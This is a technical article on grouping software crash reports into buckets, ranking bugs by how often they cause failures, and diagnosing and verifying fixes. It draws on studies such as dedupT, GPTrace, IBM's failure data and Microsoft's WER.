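In practice, different bugs can produce similar traces, and the same bug can produce different ones. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) describes two crashes of Eclipse, a program for writing software, that had the same error and the same top frame, and shared 27 consecutive frames further down. Programmers had attributed them to different bugs, and the traces differed in the calls just below the top frame. Another two Eclipse crashes came from the same bug, although one trace had an extra call in the middle.

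A similarity score can group two traces even if one has an extra call. ReBucket, a 2012 method, compares which functions two traces share and where they appear on the stack, then repeatedly merges the most similar groups. TraceSim, from 2020, counts the edits needed to turn one trace into the other, where an edit adds, removes or replaces a frame. Notepaper's menu and keyboard traces differ by one edit. TraceSim also gives frames different weights, so a function such as Main, which appears in every trace, has little effect on the score.

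### Learning what a duplicate looks like

ReBucket and TraceSim match functions by name, so they cannot recognise two differently named functions that do the same job. Newer methods train a neural network on pairs of traces that programmers have marked as duplicates or as different bugs. The network converts each trace into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that duplicates get similar lists. *S3M* (Khvorov et al., 2021) claims to be the first to use deep learning for this.

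Al Mamun and colleagues start with a language model that has already learned from ordinary text. Their method, dedupT, has four steps.

1. It keeps the top frames of the trace, usually ten, in order. Earlier research had found that when a fix changed a function listed in the trace, that function was among the top ten about 90% of the time.
2. The language model, after further training on pairs of stack traces, converts these frames into one embedding.
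3. A small network compares the embedding with that of every stored report and scores each pair.
4. Each bucket receives the score of its best-matching report, and dedupT ranks the buckets by score.

They tested dedupT on reports from the bug trackers of four open-source projects, where people had already marked the duplicates. The collections ranged from 15,293 reports for Ubuntu to 218,160 for Gnome. The table gives the percentage of duplicate reports for which each method ranked the correct bucket first. "Top-down matching" is a simple method that compares two traces frame by frame from the top.

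| Method | NetBeans | Eclipse | Gnome | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down matching | 61.8 | 66.8 | 58.6 | 62.5 |
| ReBucket | 62.2 | 67.3 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| TraceSim | 62.3 | 68.5 | 64.3 | 68.6 |
| S3M | 53.0 | 64.0 | 49.9 | 61.0 |
| dedupT | 68.1 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |

dedupT came first on all four, but it was still wrong for between a quarter and a third of the reports. Top-down matching did better than S3M everywhere, and on the two Java programs, NetBeans and Eclipse, it was within two points of TraceSim. Years of work on more elaborate scores had brought rather little.

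The learned methods had a clearer advantage in deciding whether a report belonged to any existing bucket. The measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen duplicate gets a higher top score than a randomly chosen report of a new bug, so random guessing would score 0.5. TraceSim scored between 0.72 and 0.78, S3M between 0.81 and 0.90, and dedupT between 0.89 and 0.93.

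This decision comes up often in these collections, because in three of the four, 87% to 91% of the buckets contain a single report. Some of those reports are probably duplicates that nobody marked, and a method that finds them is penalised in the scoring.

In the dedupT paper, the first author also sorted 100 Eclipse reports by hand using each method's rankings, without knowing which method had produced them. With dedupT he found the correct bucket for 89 reports and took 72 seconds per report on average. With TraceSim he found 77 and took 103 seconds. The design was fair, but he did all the sorting himself and had helped build dedupT.

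A crash-reporting service may receive thousands of reports about one bug, so bug trackers are a poor model of it. *Stack Trace Deduplication* (Shibaev, Sushentsev and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a dataset from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, with about ten times as many reports per group as the open-source datasets. Its method searches for the nearest embeddings, then passes the best candidates to a slower network that processes two traces together.

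They report that it ranked groups more accurately than the other methods on every collection. It was also the best at recognising new groups in the open-source data, but on JetBrains' own data it tied with a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI that had no special training on stack traces. Al Mamun and colleagues could not get the published code to work, so their comparison leaves this method out.

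### Grouping with general language models

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) went further by grouping crashes without training on duplicates. The crashes came from fuzzing, a form of testing in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and keeps those that crash it. The researchers had 327,071 crashes from 14 test programs and knew which of 50 bugs had caused each one.

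For each crash, GPTrace takes the full stack trace, a shorter trace without the functions' arguments, and a testing tool's description of the memory error. An OpenAI model converts all three into embeddings, which GPTrace adds together. GPTrace then looks for clusters of nearby points, trying many settings for how near they must be. Among the settings that score well, it chooses the one that produces the fewest buckets. Herter and colleagues reason that every extra bucket takes up a person's time, while a bug hidden in another bug's bucket will probably reappear in the next round of fixing.

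Purity and inverse purity measure how well the buckets of reports match the bugs. Purity is the percentage of reports that belong to the most common bug in their bucket. Inverse purity is the percentage of reports that are in the largest bucket for their bug. Suppose bug A has 60 reports, 40 in one bucket and 20 in another, and bug B has 40 reports in a third bucket. Purity is 100%, because no bucket mixes bugs, and inverse purity is (40 + 40) / 100, or 80%. If all 100 reports were in one bucket, purity would be 60% and inverse purity 100%. Low purity indicates merge errors, and low inverse purity indicates split errors.

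| Method | What it compares | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashwalk | A signature of the whole stack trace | 98% | 69% |
| GPTrace | Embeddings of traces and error descriptions | 98% | 94% |
| DeFault | A record of everything the program executed | 82% | 97% |
| Igor | The same kind of record, after shortening | 78% | 83% |

Crashwalk's signatures almost never merged two bugs, but they split single bugs into many buckets. Crashwalk made 121 buckets for the only bug in exif and 825 for the eight bugs in xmllint. GPTrace made one bucket for exif and 22 for xmllint. However, GPTrace put all the xmllint crashes into one bucket when Herter and colleagues replaced its OpenAI model with either of two models that ran on their own computer.

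The averages are a little too high for every method. Four of the 14 programs contain only one bug, so no method could group reports of different bugs together there, and purity had to be 100%. Herter and colleagues also acknowledge that the language models had probably seen the source code of these well-known programs in training.

Al Mamun and colleagues also tested a method in which an OpenAI embedding model found 20 candidates and GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, ranked them. GPT-4o ranked the correct bucket first for 43% of the Ubuntu reports, against 74% for dedupT. This is weak evidence against language models because GPT-4o is now old and the embedding search that supplied its candidates did not rank the correct bucket first for any report. The search may have had a fault, since the same embeddings reached 64% on Ubuntu with a trained network on top.

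### The cost at scale, and when a signature is enough

The table shows the time each method took per report and how many copies would have to run continuously to process 100 million reports a day, a load that WER can handle.

| Method | Time per report | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPTrace with a local model, in bulk | 7 ms | 8 |
| JetBrains' search by embedding | 8.7 ms | 10 |
| The same search with the second network | 144.5 ms | 170 |
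| OpenAI's embedding model, as JetBrains measured it | 1,021 ms | 1,200 |
| dedupT | about 2 seconds | 2,300 |
| Embedding search followed by GPT-4o | about 30 seconds | 35,000 |

These are rough figures from different machines, and searching an archive as big as WER's would take longer. But software makers don't need to run a similarity method on every report. If WER compared one report from each of the 25 million buckets in its sample, instead of all 300 million reports, it would do a twelfth of the work.

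Similarity methods have drawbacks besides their cost. They need the trace on the server. A user's machine can compute a label by itself, so with labels most reports need not include a trace. Labels are also more stable than GPTrace's groups. GPTrace chooses its settings afresh for each set of crashes, so a bucket might gain or lose reports because the grouping had changed, which would make its weekly counts hard to interpret.

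A signature made from the names of the top few functions on the call stack, without system functions, addresses and version numbers, is the best starting point for most software makers. It is enough when common bugs produce hundreds of reports each, because a few misgrouped reports then hardly affect the order in which programmers fix bugs. A maker can check the signature by having a programmer go through the 50 largest buckets and mark those that share a bug. If only a few do, the signature is good enough.

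Similarity methods are more useful when each bug produces few reports, when one bug can crash a program along many paths, or when a person has to open every bucket, as after fuzzing. Even then, if a method ranks the wrong bucket first for a quarter of duplicates, a programmer should approve each merge before it is made.

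## Ranking the bugs: how unevenly failures are spread

Once the reports are in buckets, a programmer sorts the buckets by size and starts with the largest. The order matters because failures in real programs have a skewed distribution, in which a few causes account for most of the events. Figures from IBM and Microsoft suggest that around 1% of the bugs cause half of the failures. If Notepaper instead had 1,000 bugs that each caused 40 crashes a month, the maker could start anywhere, and fixing ten of them would remove 1% of the crashes.

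### Nine IBM products

The oldest detailed evidence comes from a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM (a different Adams from Whirlwind's). According to *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990), he examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. IBM charged customers for machine use (Jones, 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*), so Adams also had a record of how long the software had run.

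With both figures he could estimate how long, on average, one customer would have to run a product before a particular bug caused a failure. Cobb and Mills reprint his results grouped into eight classes. The table gives the averages for the nine products.

| Average running time before the bug causes a failure | Share of the bugs | Share of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
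| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each class's share of the bugs divided by its running time, which shows how often the whole class causes failures. For the rarest bugs this is 33.4 / 5,000, or 0.007, and for the most frequent it is 0.4 / 1.58, or 0.25. The most frequent class therefore causes nearly 40 times as many failures as the rarest, although it contains about an eightieth as many bugs.

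For these nine products, the table supports the common claim that a third of software defects would each appear only once in 5,000 years. The share was between 31% and 34% in every product. Adams estimated the rates with a statistical model of how failures arrive, and some of the similarity between products may come from the model. The 5,000-year figure describes one customer's running time, so such a bug would appear about once a year among 5,000 customers who ran the product continuously.

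The two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the bugs and cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent contain 1.4% of the bugs and cause 53.7% of the failures. Cobb and Mills use this contrast to argue that trying to test every path through a program mostly finds bugs that hardly matter to users, because it is as likely to find a rare bug as a frequent one. Tests drawn at random from actual use of the program find bugs in proportion to the failures those bugs cause. Cobb and Mills calculate that each fix then improves reliability 21 times as much as a fix from path testing, though the rounded figures in the table give a factor nearer 30.

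Crash reporting has the same advantage, because the users' own work serves as the test. Before Windows Vista went on general sale, its programmers fixed over 100,000 bugs found by code-analysis tools. WER then isolated over 5,000 more in the beta releases. Glerum and colleagues consider these later bugs crucial, because the tools had missed them and users were running into them.

Boehm and Basili (2001) give a more dramatic figure for IBM in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, writing that about 0.3% of the defects in nine large IBM products caused about 90% of the downtime. Downtime depends on how long failures last as well as how many there are. But if these are Adams's nine products, the failures from that 0.3% would have to last about 30 times as long as the others for both sets of figures to be right. Boehm and Basili do not show how they reached their number, so Cobb and Mills's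 table is safer to quote.

### What Microsoft's reports showed

Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, gave the best-known version of the finding in a letter to customers, reprinted in eWEEK's *Full Text of 10/02 Ballmer Memo* (2002). He wrote that about 20% of the bugs in Microsoft's crash reports caused 80% of the errors, and that 1% caused half. He gave no data and did not define a bug, but he was probably describing buckets, since the reporting system counted those.

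Ballmer also listed what the company had fixed using the reports. The first service pack (a large bundle of fixes) for Windows XP addressed 29% of the errors involving Windows and the programs running on it. The second service pack for Office XP eliminated more than half of that product's errors. He did not say how many fixes this took, which would have tested his claim better.

Pratley's *Watson*, a 2004 blog post, describes the same discovery from inside Microsoft's Office group. Near the end of work on Office XP, his colleagues collected reports inside the company for a few months and then from outside users of the last beta version. They sorted the buckets from largest to smallest and called the result a crash curve. The bucket with the most reports was at the left, and at the far right was a long line of buckets with one report each. In one Office program, a single bug caused 27% of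 the crashes.

WER's figures for the Office 2010 trial are more detailed. Glerum and colleagues ranked each program's buckets by size and calculated the percentage of buckets that accounted for each quarter of the reports. The second column below adds their percentages for the first two quarters.

| Program | Buckets with the first quarter of reports | Buckets with the first half | Buckets with the last quarter |
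|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 0.23% | 1.92% | 88.4% |
| Outlook | 0.06% | 0.58% | 93.1% |
| PowerPoint | 0.11% | 0.60% | 91.4% |
| Word | 0.06% | 0.33% | 91.7% |

In Word, about one bucket in 300 accounted for half of the reports, while the least common buckets, more than 90% of the total, accounted for a quarter. Three weeks into the trial, the programmers had fixed bugs responsible for over 22% of the reports.

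One bug can fill several buckets, and the Office trial had many of these split errors, so the percentages need care. Suppose ten of a program's 1,000 buckets contain half the reports, but 500 of the smaller buckets are fragments of the ten biggest bugs. The program then has only 500 bugs, and ten of them is 2%, not 1%. The number of repairs is more reliable than the percentage. If no bucket mixes bugs, the ten largest buckets come from at most ten bugs, and fixing those bugs removes at least half of the failures. Merge errors can make that number too low, because a large bucket may need several repairs.

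Adams identified IBM's bugs by tracing failures to their origins, not by sorting them automatically. In both his data and Microsoft's, about 1% of the bugs cause half of the failures, so bucketing mistakes cannot be the main reason for the skew.

This evidence is well known but limited. It comes from two companies, and two of the Microsoft figures are remarks without supporting data. Jones calls Adams's data set tiny, but it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. Most others list the faults users reported but not the number of users.

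### Why a few bugs cause most failures

Jones sets out the mechanism in Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models*, a post on his blog. Three things must happen before a user sees a failure. A programmer makes a mistake in the code, the user gives the program input that triggers the mistake, and the effect spreads far enough through the program to become visible. The rate at which a bug causes visible failures is therefore a product:

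failures per month = times the code runs × chance that a run triggers the bug × chance that the effect shows

The factors each vary a great deal, and multiplying them widens the differences. The table multiplies them for four Notepaper bugs, using invented numbers. The third factor is always 1 because every failure in the example is a crash.

| Bug | Times the code runs in a month | Chance of a crash per run | Crashes in a month |
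|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a document with no name | 10,000,000 | 1 in 250 | 40,000 |
| Dividing by zero while saving | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Printing address labels with no printer | 10,000 | 1 in 250 | 40 |
| Printing a label with a very long name | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

The code for saving runs 1,000 times as often as the code for labels, and the easily triggered bugs are 400 times as likely to cause a crash as the others. The easily triggered bug in the saving code is therefore 400,000 times as frequent as the harder-to-trigger bug in the label code. It causes over 99% of the crashes, though the programmer who wrote it was no more careless than the one who wrote the label code.

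A skew can also appear in a program that has only one job. In a case Jones discusses in Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), Nagel and Skrivan tested programs that calculated a result from input values, and traced the coding mistakes behind the wrong results. One mistake caused around 80% of the wrong results and a second caused 16%. Once they had fixed those two, other mistakes began to cause wrong results. These programs have no features that are used more than others, so the difference must come mainly from how many inputs lead to each mistake.

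Some bugs are still frequent after release because testers find the bugs that are frequent on their own machines, and users' machines differ. Pratley wrote that Office always seemed "disturbingly rock solid" when it shipped, but many users had extra software that interfered with it. His group had thought of the grammar checkers that Microsoft licensed from other companies for some European languages as fairly harmless, but they caused huge numbers of crashes in countries such as Italy and the Netherlands.

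### An illustration with 10,000 bugs

A simple formula shows what a skew of this size means for the work. Suppose a program has 10,000 bugs and each causes failures at a rate proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most frequent bug causes half as many failures as the first, and the hundredth causes a hundredth as many. The total is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 9.79

in units of the first bug's failures. The sum of the first 100 terms is about 5.19, so the top 100 bugs cause 5.19 / 9.79, or 53%, of the failures.

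| Bugs fixed, most frequent first | Share of all bugs | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 100 | 1% | 53% |
| 200 | 2% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 93% |

Under the formula, the top 1% of bugs cause 53% of the failures and the top 20% cause 84%, close to Ballmer's 50% and 80%. The top 0.06% cause a quarter of the failures and the top 0.75% cause half, which is close to the Office 2010 figures.

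This illustration is not fitted to any program's data. Its results depend on the number of bugs, which nobody knows for a real program. With 1,000 bugs instead of 10,000, the top 1% would cause only 39% of the failures. With 10,000 bugs, the top bug causes 10% of the failures, compared with 27% in the Office program that Pratley described. The formula also assumes that every fix works and that no new bugs appear.

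### When to stop

The first 100 repairs in the illustration remove 53% of the failures, but the next 100 remove only 7%. After that, each further 7% takes twice as many repairs as the one before. The next 7% takes 200 repairs, and the last 7% takes 5,000. If a repair takes a programmer two days, the first 100 take 200 working days. The last 5,000 would take about 40 years and remove about a seventh as many failures.

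Fixing bugs also flattens the curve. Once the top 100 bugs are fixed, the new top 1% cause only 15% of the remaining failures, so the ranking becomes less useful. Glerum and colleagues saw a milder change in Windows, where the 500 largest buckets accounted for 65% of all reports from Windows Vista and 58% of those from its first service pack.

The service pack's seven-point drop could reflect a large improvement. In the illustration, the top 500 bugs cause 69% of the failures, and fixing just the three most frequent bugs, which cause 19% of all failures, lowers the new top 500's share to 62%. A similar drop could also occur with no improvement, because the percentages describe how the reports are divided among the buckets, not how many reports there are. The service pack also had its own version numbers, so its crashes went into new buckets. The maker has to look at the number of failures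 per user to tell whether the software has improved.

Fixing a few bugs can greatly reduce a company's share of crashes. In May 2007, a company whose software ran inside the Windows kernel began using WER. It dealt with its top 20 reported issues within 30 days. Within five months, as WER directed users to the fixes, its share of all kernel crashes fell from 7.6% to 3.8%.

The Office 2003 programmers fixed so many of the crashes and hangs reported by beta users that they reached the other end of the curve, where each bucket held only a handful of reports. Pratley described this as being "in the weeds", and found it hard to tell whether a bucket there came from a real problem or from a tester trying to reproduce a known bug.

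Every repair also risks introducing a new bug, and that risk is the same whether the original bug is frequent or rare. In Pratley's example, a toolbar button sometimes displays incorrectly. A programmer fixes it just before release, and the change makes the program crash on machines with certain video cards. Adams warned that fixes could introduce new errors, and Cobb and Mills go further, writing that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix bugs.

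Because repairs can introduce new bugs, some bugs are too rare to be worth fixing. Suppose one repair in 20 introduces a new bug, and such a bug causes 1,000 crashes a month on average. Each repair then adds an expected 50 crashes a month. Fixing a bug that causes 500 crashes a month is clearly worthwhile, but fixing one that causes 30 would on average make the program worse. Adams reached a similar conclusion about when customers should install fixes. Most of the benefit of installing them in advance came from a small number of frequent bugs that customers found early. For most bugs found later, after the software had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to install the fix only if the bug caused trouble.

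New code keeps adding bugs that rank among the most frequent causes of crashes, so developers have to keep finding and fixing them. Glerum and colleagues compared crashes from different kinds of Windows driver in 2004, 2005 and 2006, measuring them relative to hardware failures. Crashes fell every year for every kind except storage and anti-virus drivers. They could not explain the result for storage drivers. They thought anti-virus makers were under constant pressure to add features and rewrite their software, which led to periodic bursts of new errors.

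The right time to stop fixing bugs therefore depends on how many failures the next fix would prevent, compared with its cost and risk. The percentage of bugs already fixed is a poor guide, because a maker could prevent half of the failures by fixing 1% of the bugs, and could still have missed the most frequent bug after fixing 50%.

### Counting reports, machines or harm

The WER group's early motto, "data not decibels", meant that programmers should fix the bugs that affect the most users, not those of the loudest customers. In practice, programmers sorted buckets by number of reports, which is not exactly the number of affected users. Some first totaled the reports for each function across its buckets, chose the function with the highest total, and then worked through its buckets from largest to smallest. Errors at different places in a function often have the same cause, so this method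 partly corrects for reports of one bug being split across several buckets.

The number of reports for a bug is usually a fair substitute for the number of users affected. In a trial of a prerelease version of MSN Explorer with 3.6 million users, fewer than 0.18% had two or more failures in 30 days, so few people could have reported the same bug repeatedly. Report counts overstate the number of users when a program crashes in a loop, as the Vista desktop did on machines infected with the Renos malware. If reports include an identifier, as Crashpad's do, the software maker can guard against this by counting each machine once per bucket.

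Neither count measures harm. The next table shows one month of reports for four more or less serious Notepaper bugs, again with invented numbers.

| Bug | Reports | Machines | Work lost per crash | Total work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes repeatedly at start-up | 27,000 | 50 | 1 minute | 450 hours |
| Crashes while closing | 20,000 | 15,000 | None | None |
| Crashes on saving a nameless document | 18,000 | 17,000 | 10 minutes | 3,000 hours |
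| Crashes and destroys the saved file | 300 | 300 | 20 hours | 6,000 hours |

The start-up loop generates the most reports, the nameless-document bug affects the most machines, and the bug that destroys files causes the most lost work. The file-destroying bug has the fewest reports, 1.7% as many as the nameless-document bug. Ranking by lost work still doesn't account for the harm to the 50 people who cannot use Notepaper because it will not start.

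Harm is the best basis for the ranking but the hardest to measure. A crash report shows which function failed but not what the user lost. The type of report gives some idea, since a kernel crash interrupts every program on the machine and a ship assert interrupts nothing, but beyond that somebody has to judge how much harm the bug does. Security bugs need separate treatment because the number of accidental crashes has little to do with the danger. A memory error that crashes ten machines may allow an attacker to take over millions.

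A worldwide ranking can also hide a serious problem in a small group. If 2% of Notepaper's users write in Dutch and a faulty grammar checker doubles their crashes, the total rises by only about 2%. The bug may rank low even though it is the main reason Dutch users find the program unreliable. Ranking the buckets separately for each language or region would bring it to the top of the Dutch list.

### Where the bugs are

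The claim that failures are skewed is different from the claim that most bugs are in a small part of the code, though people often confuse the two. Boehm and Basili state as a rule that about 80% of defects come from 20% of the modules and about half the modules have no defects. A module is a unit of source code, often a single file. The studies behind the rule found between 60% and 90% of defects in the worst 20% of modules.

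Either claim could be true without the other. If each of 100 files had one bug, and one of those bugs caused 80% of the crashes, the failures would be skewed but the bugs would be spread evenly over the files. If 20 of the files contained 80 of the 100 bugs, and every bug caused the same number of crashes, the bugs would be concentrated in a few files but the failures would be spread evenly over the bugs. The claim about files might help a software maker decide which code to review or rewrite before release, but it doesn't help rank crash reports.

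Studies of modules usually leave out how often each defect is reported, which is the number that matters for ranking. For example, *An Empirical Evaluation of System and Regression Testing*, by Gittens, Lutfiyya and colleagues, studied 221 modules of a large commercial product and excluded repeat reports of the same defect as duplicates. That is reasonable for finding out where bugs are, but it gives a defect that one customer met the same weight as one that thousands met.

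The claim about modules is also less certain than its round numbers make it seem. According to Gittens and colleagues, Fenton and Ohlsson tested several common beliefs about software defects, including this one. They found no support for the belief that finding more errors before release means customers will find more afterwards. They concluded that fixed laws of software engineering are difficult to state because many of the results seem to vary from project to project. In 2018, Walkinshaw and Minku examined which files programmers had changed to fix reported faults in 100 open-source projects. According to Shape of Code, they found the 80/20 split "somewhat fuzzy in practice", and no meaningful link between a file's number of fixes and measurements of its source code.

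Jones suspects that the pattern, where it exists, comes from how much the code is used. Programmers fix the bugs users report, and users can report only bugs in code they run. A file with no known bugs may be well written, or it may contain a feature that hardly anyone uses. He tried to test this on a few of Walkinshaw and Minku's projects by having two AI coding tools sort the files by purpose and check whether the frequently fixed ones had related purposes. Both found at most a weak connection. Older files also had more time to accumulate fixes, and the data did not include file ages, so Jones concluded that he could not settle the question with it.

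Another study fits his explanation somewhat better. Gu, Han, Kim and Zhang examined several releases of four open-source programs and found that they could better predict whether a file would need repairs in the next release if they knew about faults in the files connected to it by function calls. They took this as a sign that mistakes spread between connected files. Jones points out that a user who runs one file probably runs the files connected to it too, which would produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to trace calls between individual functions or know how often users ran each one.

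## Finding the cause and checking that the fix worked

A programmer who opens the largest bucket knows which bug to work on but may not know why the program fails. Notepaper's bug is easy to diagnose because a single dump has a zero where an address should be. Many bugs leave less evidence. The stack may list only well-tested Windows code, and the function at fault may have finished long before the crash. One report of such a bug is nearly useless, but a programmer with thousands of them can look for what the failing machines have in common.

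### Comparing the failing machines with the rest

Glerum and colleagues describe a wave of crashes in Windows' event tracing code, which had begun to use invalid memory addresses. The code was reputable, so the programmers searched the reports for another explanation. They found that 96% of the failing computers were running a particular driver from another company, a far higher share than among all computers. Microsoft contacted the company, which found the bug in its own code.

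The 96% means little unless we know what share of all computers have the driver. Suppose 1,000 computers in a million crash, and 960 of those have the driver. If 10% of the million have it, a computer with the driver is over 200 times as likely to crash as one without it. If 90% have it, a computer with the driver is less than three times as likely to crash.

Microsoft had no list of the drivers on every Windows computer, so it estimated how common each driver normally was from all its other error reports. Each kernel crash report lists the machine's devices and drivers. The comparison group consisted of computers that had crashed for other reasons, so a driver that causes many kinds of crash would be too common in that group as well and would look less suspicious than it should.

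Small buckets can also be misleading. A harmless driver that runs on a fifth of all computers has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of appearing in all five reports in a bucket of five. A programmer who checks hundreds of such drivers will sometimes find one that does. With 50 reports, this coincidence is practically impossible. Even a strong association does not prove the cause, since a driver may come preinstalled on a laptop that has some other fault.

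The method is especially useful because it can identify faulty code that doesn't appear on any stack. Microsoft's programmers have used it to find bugs that occur only with a particular combination of modules from several companies.

### Testing an explanation on 10,000 dumps

A programmer who suspects a cause can test it directly on the dumps. One Windows programmer was working on a problem with the plug-and-play lock, which is in the part of Windows that handles devices. A lock lets one thread at a time use shared data and makes the others wait. A single dump shows which thread held the lock in one failure, but that thread may have held it only by an accident of timing.

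The programmers wrote a debugger expression to extract the lock's holder from a dump, ran it on 10,000 dumps, and counted how many had the same holder. According to Glerum and colleagues, the analysis led to a bug fix and a new heuristic for !analyze.

The same procedure works for any explanation that predicts something about the memory of every failing machine. If 9,900 of the 10,000 dumps fit the prediction, the other 100 may come from a second bug in the same bucket. If only half fit, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. A good fit is weaker evidence for an explanation than a bad fit is against it, because another explanation might predict the same lock holder. WER collects few dumps by default, so the programmer usually has to request more before running a test on this scale.

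### Which code crashes Windows

Few outsiders can do this kind of work, because software makers rarely share their crash reports. For *Windows XP Kernel Crash Analysis* (2006), Ganapathi, Ganapathi and Patterson collected data from volunteers through BOINC, a platform that lets people lend their idle computers to research projects. They wrote a program that gathered the minidumps Windows had saved after each kernel crash. About 3,500 people signed up. In a year, 617 of them sent data on 2,528 crashes, which the researchers analyzed with Microsoft's public debugging tools.

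| Source of the crash | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the operating system | 726 | 29% |
| Graphics drivers | 495 | 20% |
| Drivers belonging to applications, such as anti-virus programs | 482 | 19% |
| Network drivers | 338 | 13% |
| Memory corruption with no clear culprit | 136 | 5% |
| Audio drivers | 130 | 5% |
| Storage drivers | 106 | 4% |
| Other or unknown | 115 | 5% |

The five rows of drivers add up to 61% of the crashes. Glerum and colleagues write that Ganapathi's group traced over 75% of system failures to poorly written device drivers, but the 75% in the group's 2006 paper is the share of crashes from code written by seven organisations, one of which is Microsoft. The paper's own counts for those seven add up to only 56% of all the crashes. The 75% probably leaves out crashes in code whose author the researchers could not identify.

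The true share for drivers may well be above 61%. Microsoft does not publish other companies' symbols, and when the researchers compared the public symbols with Microsoft's internal ones, the results differed for about 10% of the dumps. The analysis with public symbols wrongly attributed several crashes to Microsoft's kernel instead of other companies' code.

However, the sample was small and self-selected. One volunteer reported more than 200 crashes, about 8% of the total, while 443 reported one each. Ganapathi and colleagues say their data do not represent all PCs.

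They also had no figures for how many computers ran each driver. Intel's graphics driver caused 275 crashes, more than any other file, but it was also on many PCs. The counts are a sensible guide to which company to call first, but they can't show whose drivers are worst, for the same reason that 96% meant little by itself.

### Learning from runs that succeed

Crash reports describe only failures. *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (Liblit, Aiken and colleagues, 2003) proposed collecting a little data from successful runs too. The method adds checks to a program. Each check tests a predicate, which is a statement that is true or false at one point in the code. In Notepaper's SaveDocument, one predicate might be "the name's address is zero". To keep the program fast, each check often runs only about once in every 100 times the program reaches it. When the program ends, it reports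 which predicates the checks found true at least once and whether the run failed.

In 2005 Liblit, Naik and colleagues, in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, showed how to find several bugs at once in such data. They calculate three numbers for each predicate:

- Failure is the share of runs that failed, among the runs in which the predicate was true.
- Context is the share of runs that failed, among all the runs in which the program checked the predicate, whether it was true or false.
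- Increase is Failure minus Context.

The next table uses invented counts for 10,000 Notepaper runs, of which 100 failed, 40 of them because of the nameless-document bug.

| Predicate | Runs where true (failed / succeeded) | Runs where checked (failed / succeeded) | Failure | Context | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document has over ten pages | 55 / 4,945 | 100 / 9,900 | 1.1% | 1% | 0.1 points |
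| The name's address is zero | 40 / 0 | 100 / 9,900 | 100% | 1% | 99 points |
| The placeholder title is "Untitled" | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The third predicate has a perfect Failure score but doesn't explain the crash. The program checks it on a line that runs only for nameless documents, and every run that reaches that line is already going to crash. Subtracting Context removes this predicate and leaves the condition that caused the crash.

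Ranking the predicates is harder. The researchers put nine bugs into MOSS, a program that detects copied software, and ran it on about 32,000 random inputs. When they ranked the predicates by the number of failing runs in which each was true, the top one was true in 5,045 failing runs but also in 22,554 successful runs. When they ranked by Increase, the top one was never true in a successful run, but it was true in only 23 failing runs. They settled on the harmonic mean of Increase and the log-scaled failure count, which is high only when both are high. The top predicate was then true in 1,585 failing runs and no successful runs.

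The program then discards every run in which the top-ranked predicate was true and ranks the remaining predicates again, much as a programmer fixes the bug behind the largest bucket and moves to the next. This reduced 202,998 predicates to 21, and the first eight covered all seven bugs that had caused failures. The other two bugs caused none, because one never occurred in the test and the other was harmless when it did.

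Ten to forty failing runs were enough to isolate a bug. If a bug makes one run in 1,000 fail, collecting that many failures requires reports from 10,000 to 40,000 runs.

Across five programs, Liblit and colleagues found that the stack trace helped in about half the cases and was nearly worthless in the rest. EXIF, a program that handles image data, crashed in memcpy while saving a file, and the trace listed only the functions that save. The best predicate was in the function that had loaded the file. That function had returned early on an oversized entry, before reserving memory for its data, and the saving code later tried to copy from the memory that was never reserved.

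One of the nine MOSS bugs produced wrong output without crashing, and the method found it too. But the method requires someone to label each run as a success or a failure, and the researchers could do this only because they had a correct copy of MOSS to compare against.

They generated all these runs themselves. In the field, users whose programs work would have to run the checks and send the reports. Glerum's group rejected this for WER after a 30-day study of MSN Explorer in which less than 1% of users met any error, so nearly everyone would have borne the overhead without benefit. WER instead has a few machines turn on extra checks after they have failed. GWP-ASan later reduced the overhead of sampling enough to run it everywhere, but only for memory errors.

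### Sending out the fix and counting again

A fix helps only the people who install it. WER keeps a table that matches buckets to web pages that explain what to do, and it sends the user the matching page at the end of the exchange. One entry can cover many buckets. For example, anyone who had a problem with the original release of Word 2003 got a link to the latest service pack. In 2009, 47% of kernel crash reports led to a software update. If those updates were the right ones, nearly half of the reported kernel crashes came from problems that already had a fix.

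The maker then checks that the bucket shrinks. The version number in the bucket label complicates this check. Notepaper's 18,000 reports a month are about 4,200 a week. The table shows what would happen to them as users move from version 2.1 to version 2.2, both if the repair in 2.2 works and if it doesn't.

| Users on version 2.2 | Weekly reports from 2.1 | From 2.2, if the fix works | From 2.2, if it fails |
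|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2,100 | 0 | 2,100 |
| 90% | 420 | 0 | 3,780 |

The old bucket shrinks at the same rate whether or not the fix worked, because its size depends on how many people have upgraded. A programmer who watched only that bucket would think a useless repair had succeeded. The test is whether the same crash, grouped by function name, turns up in 2.2.

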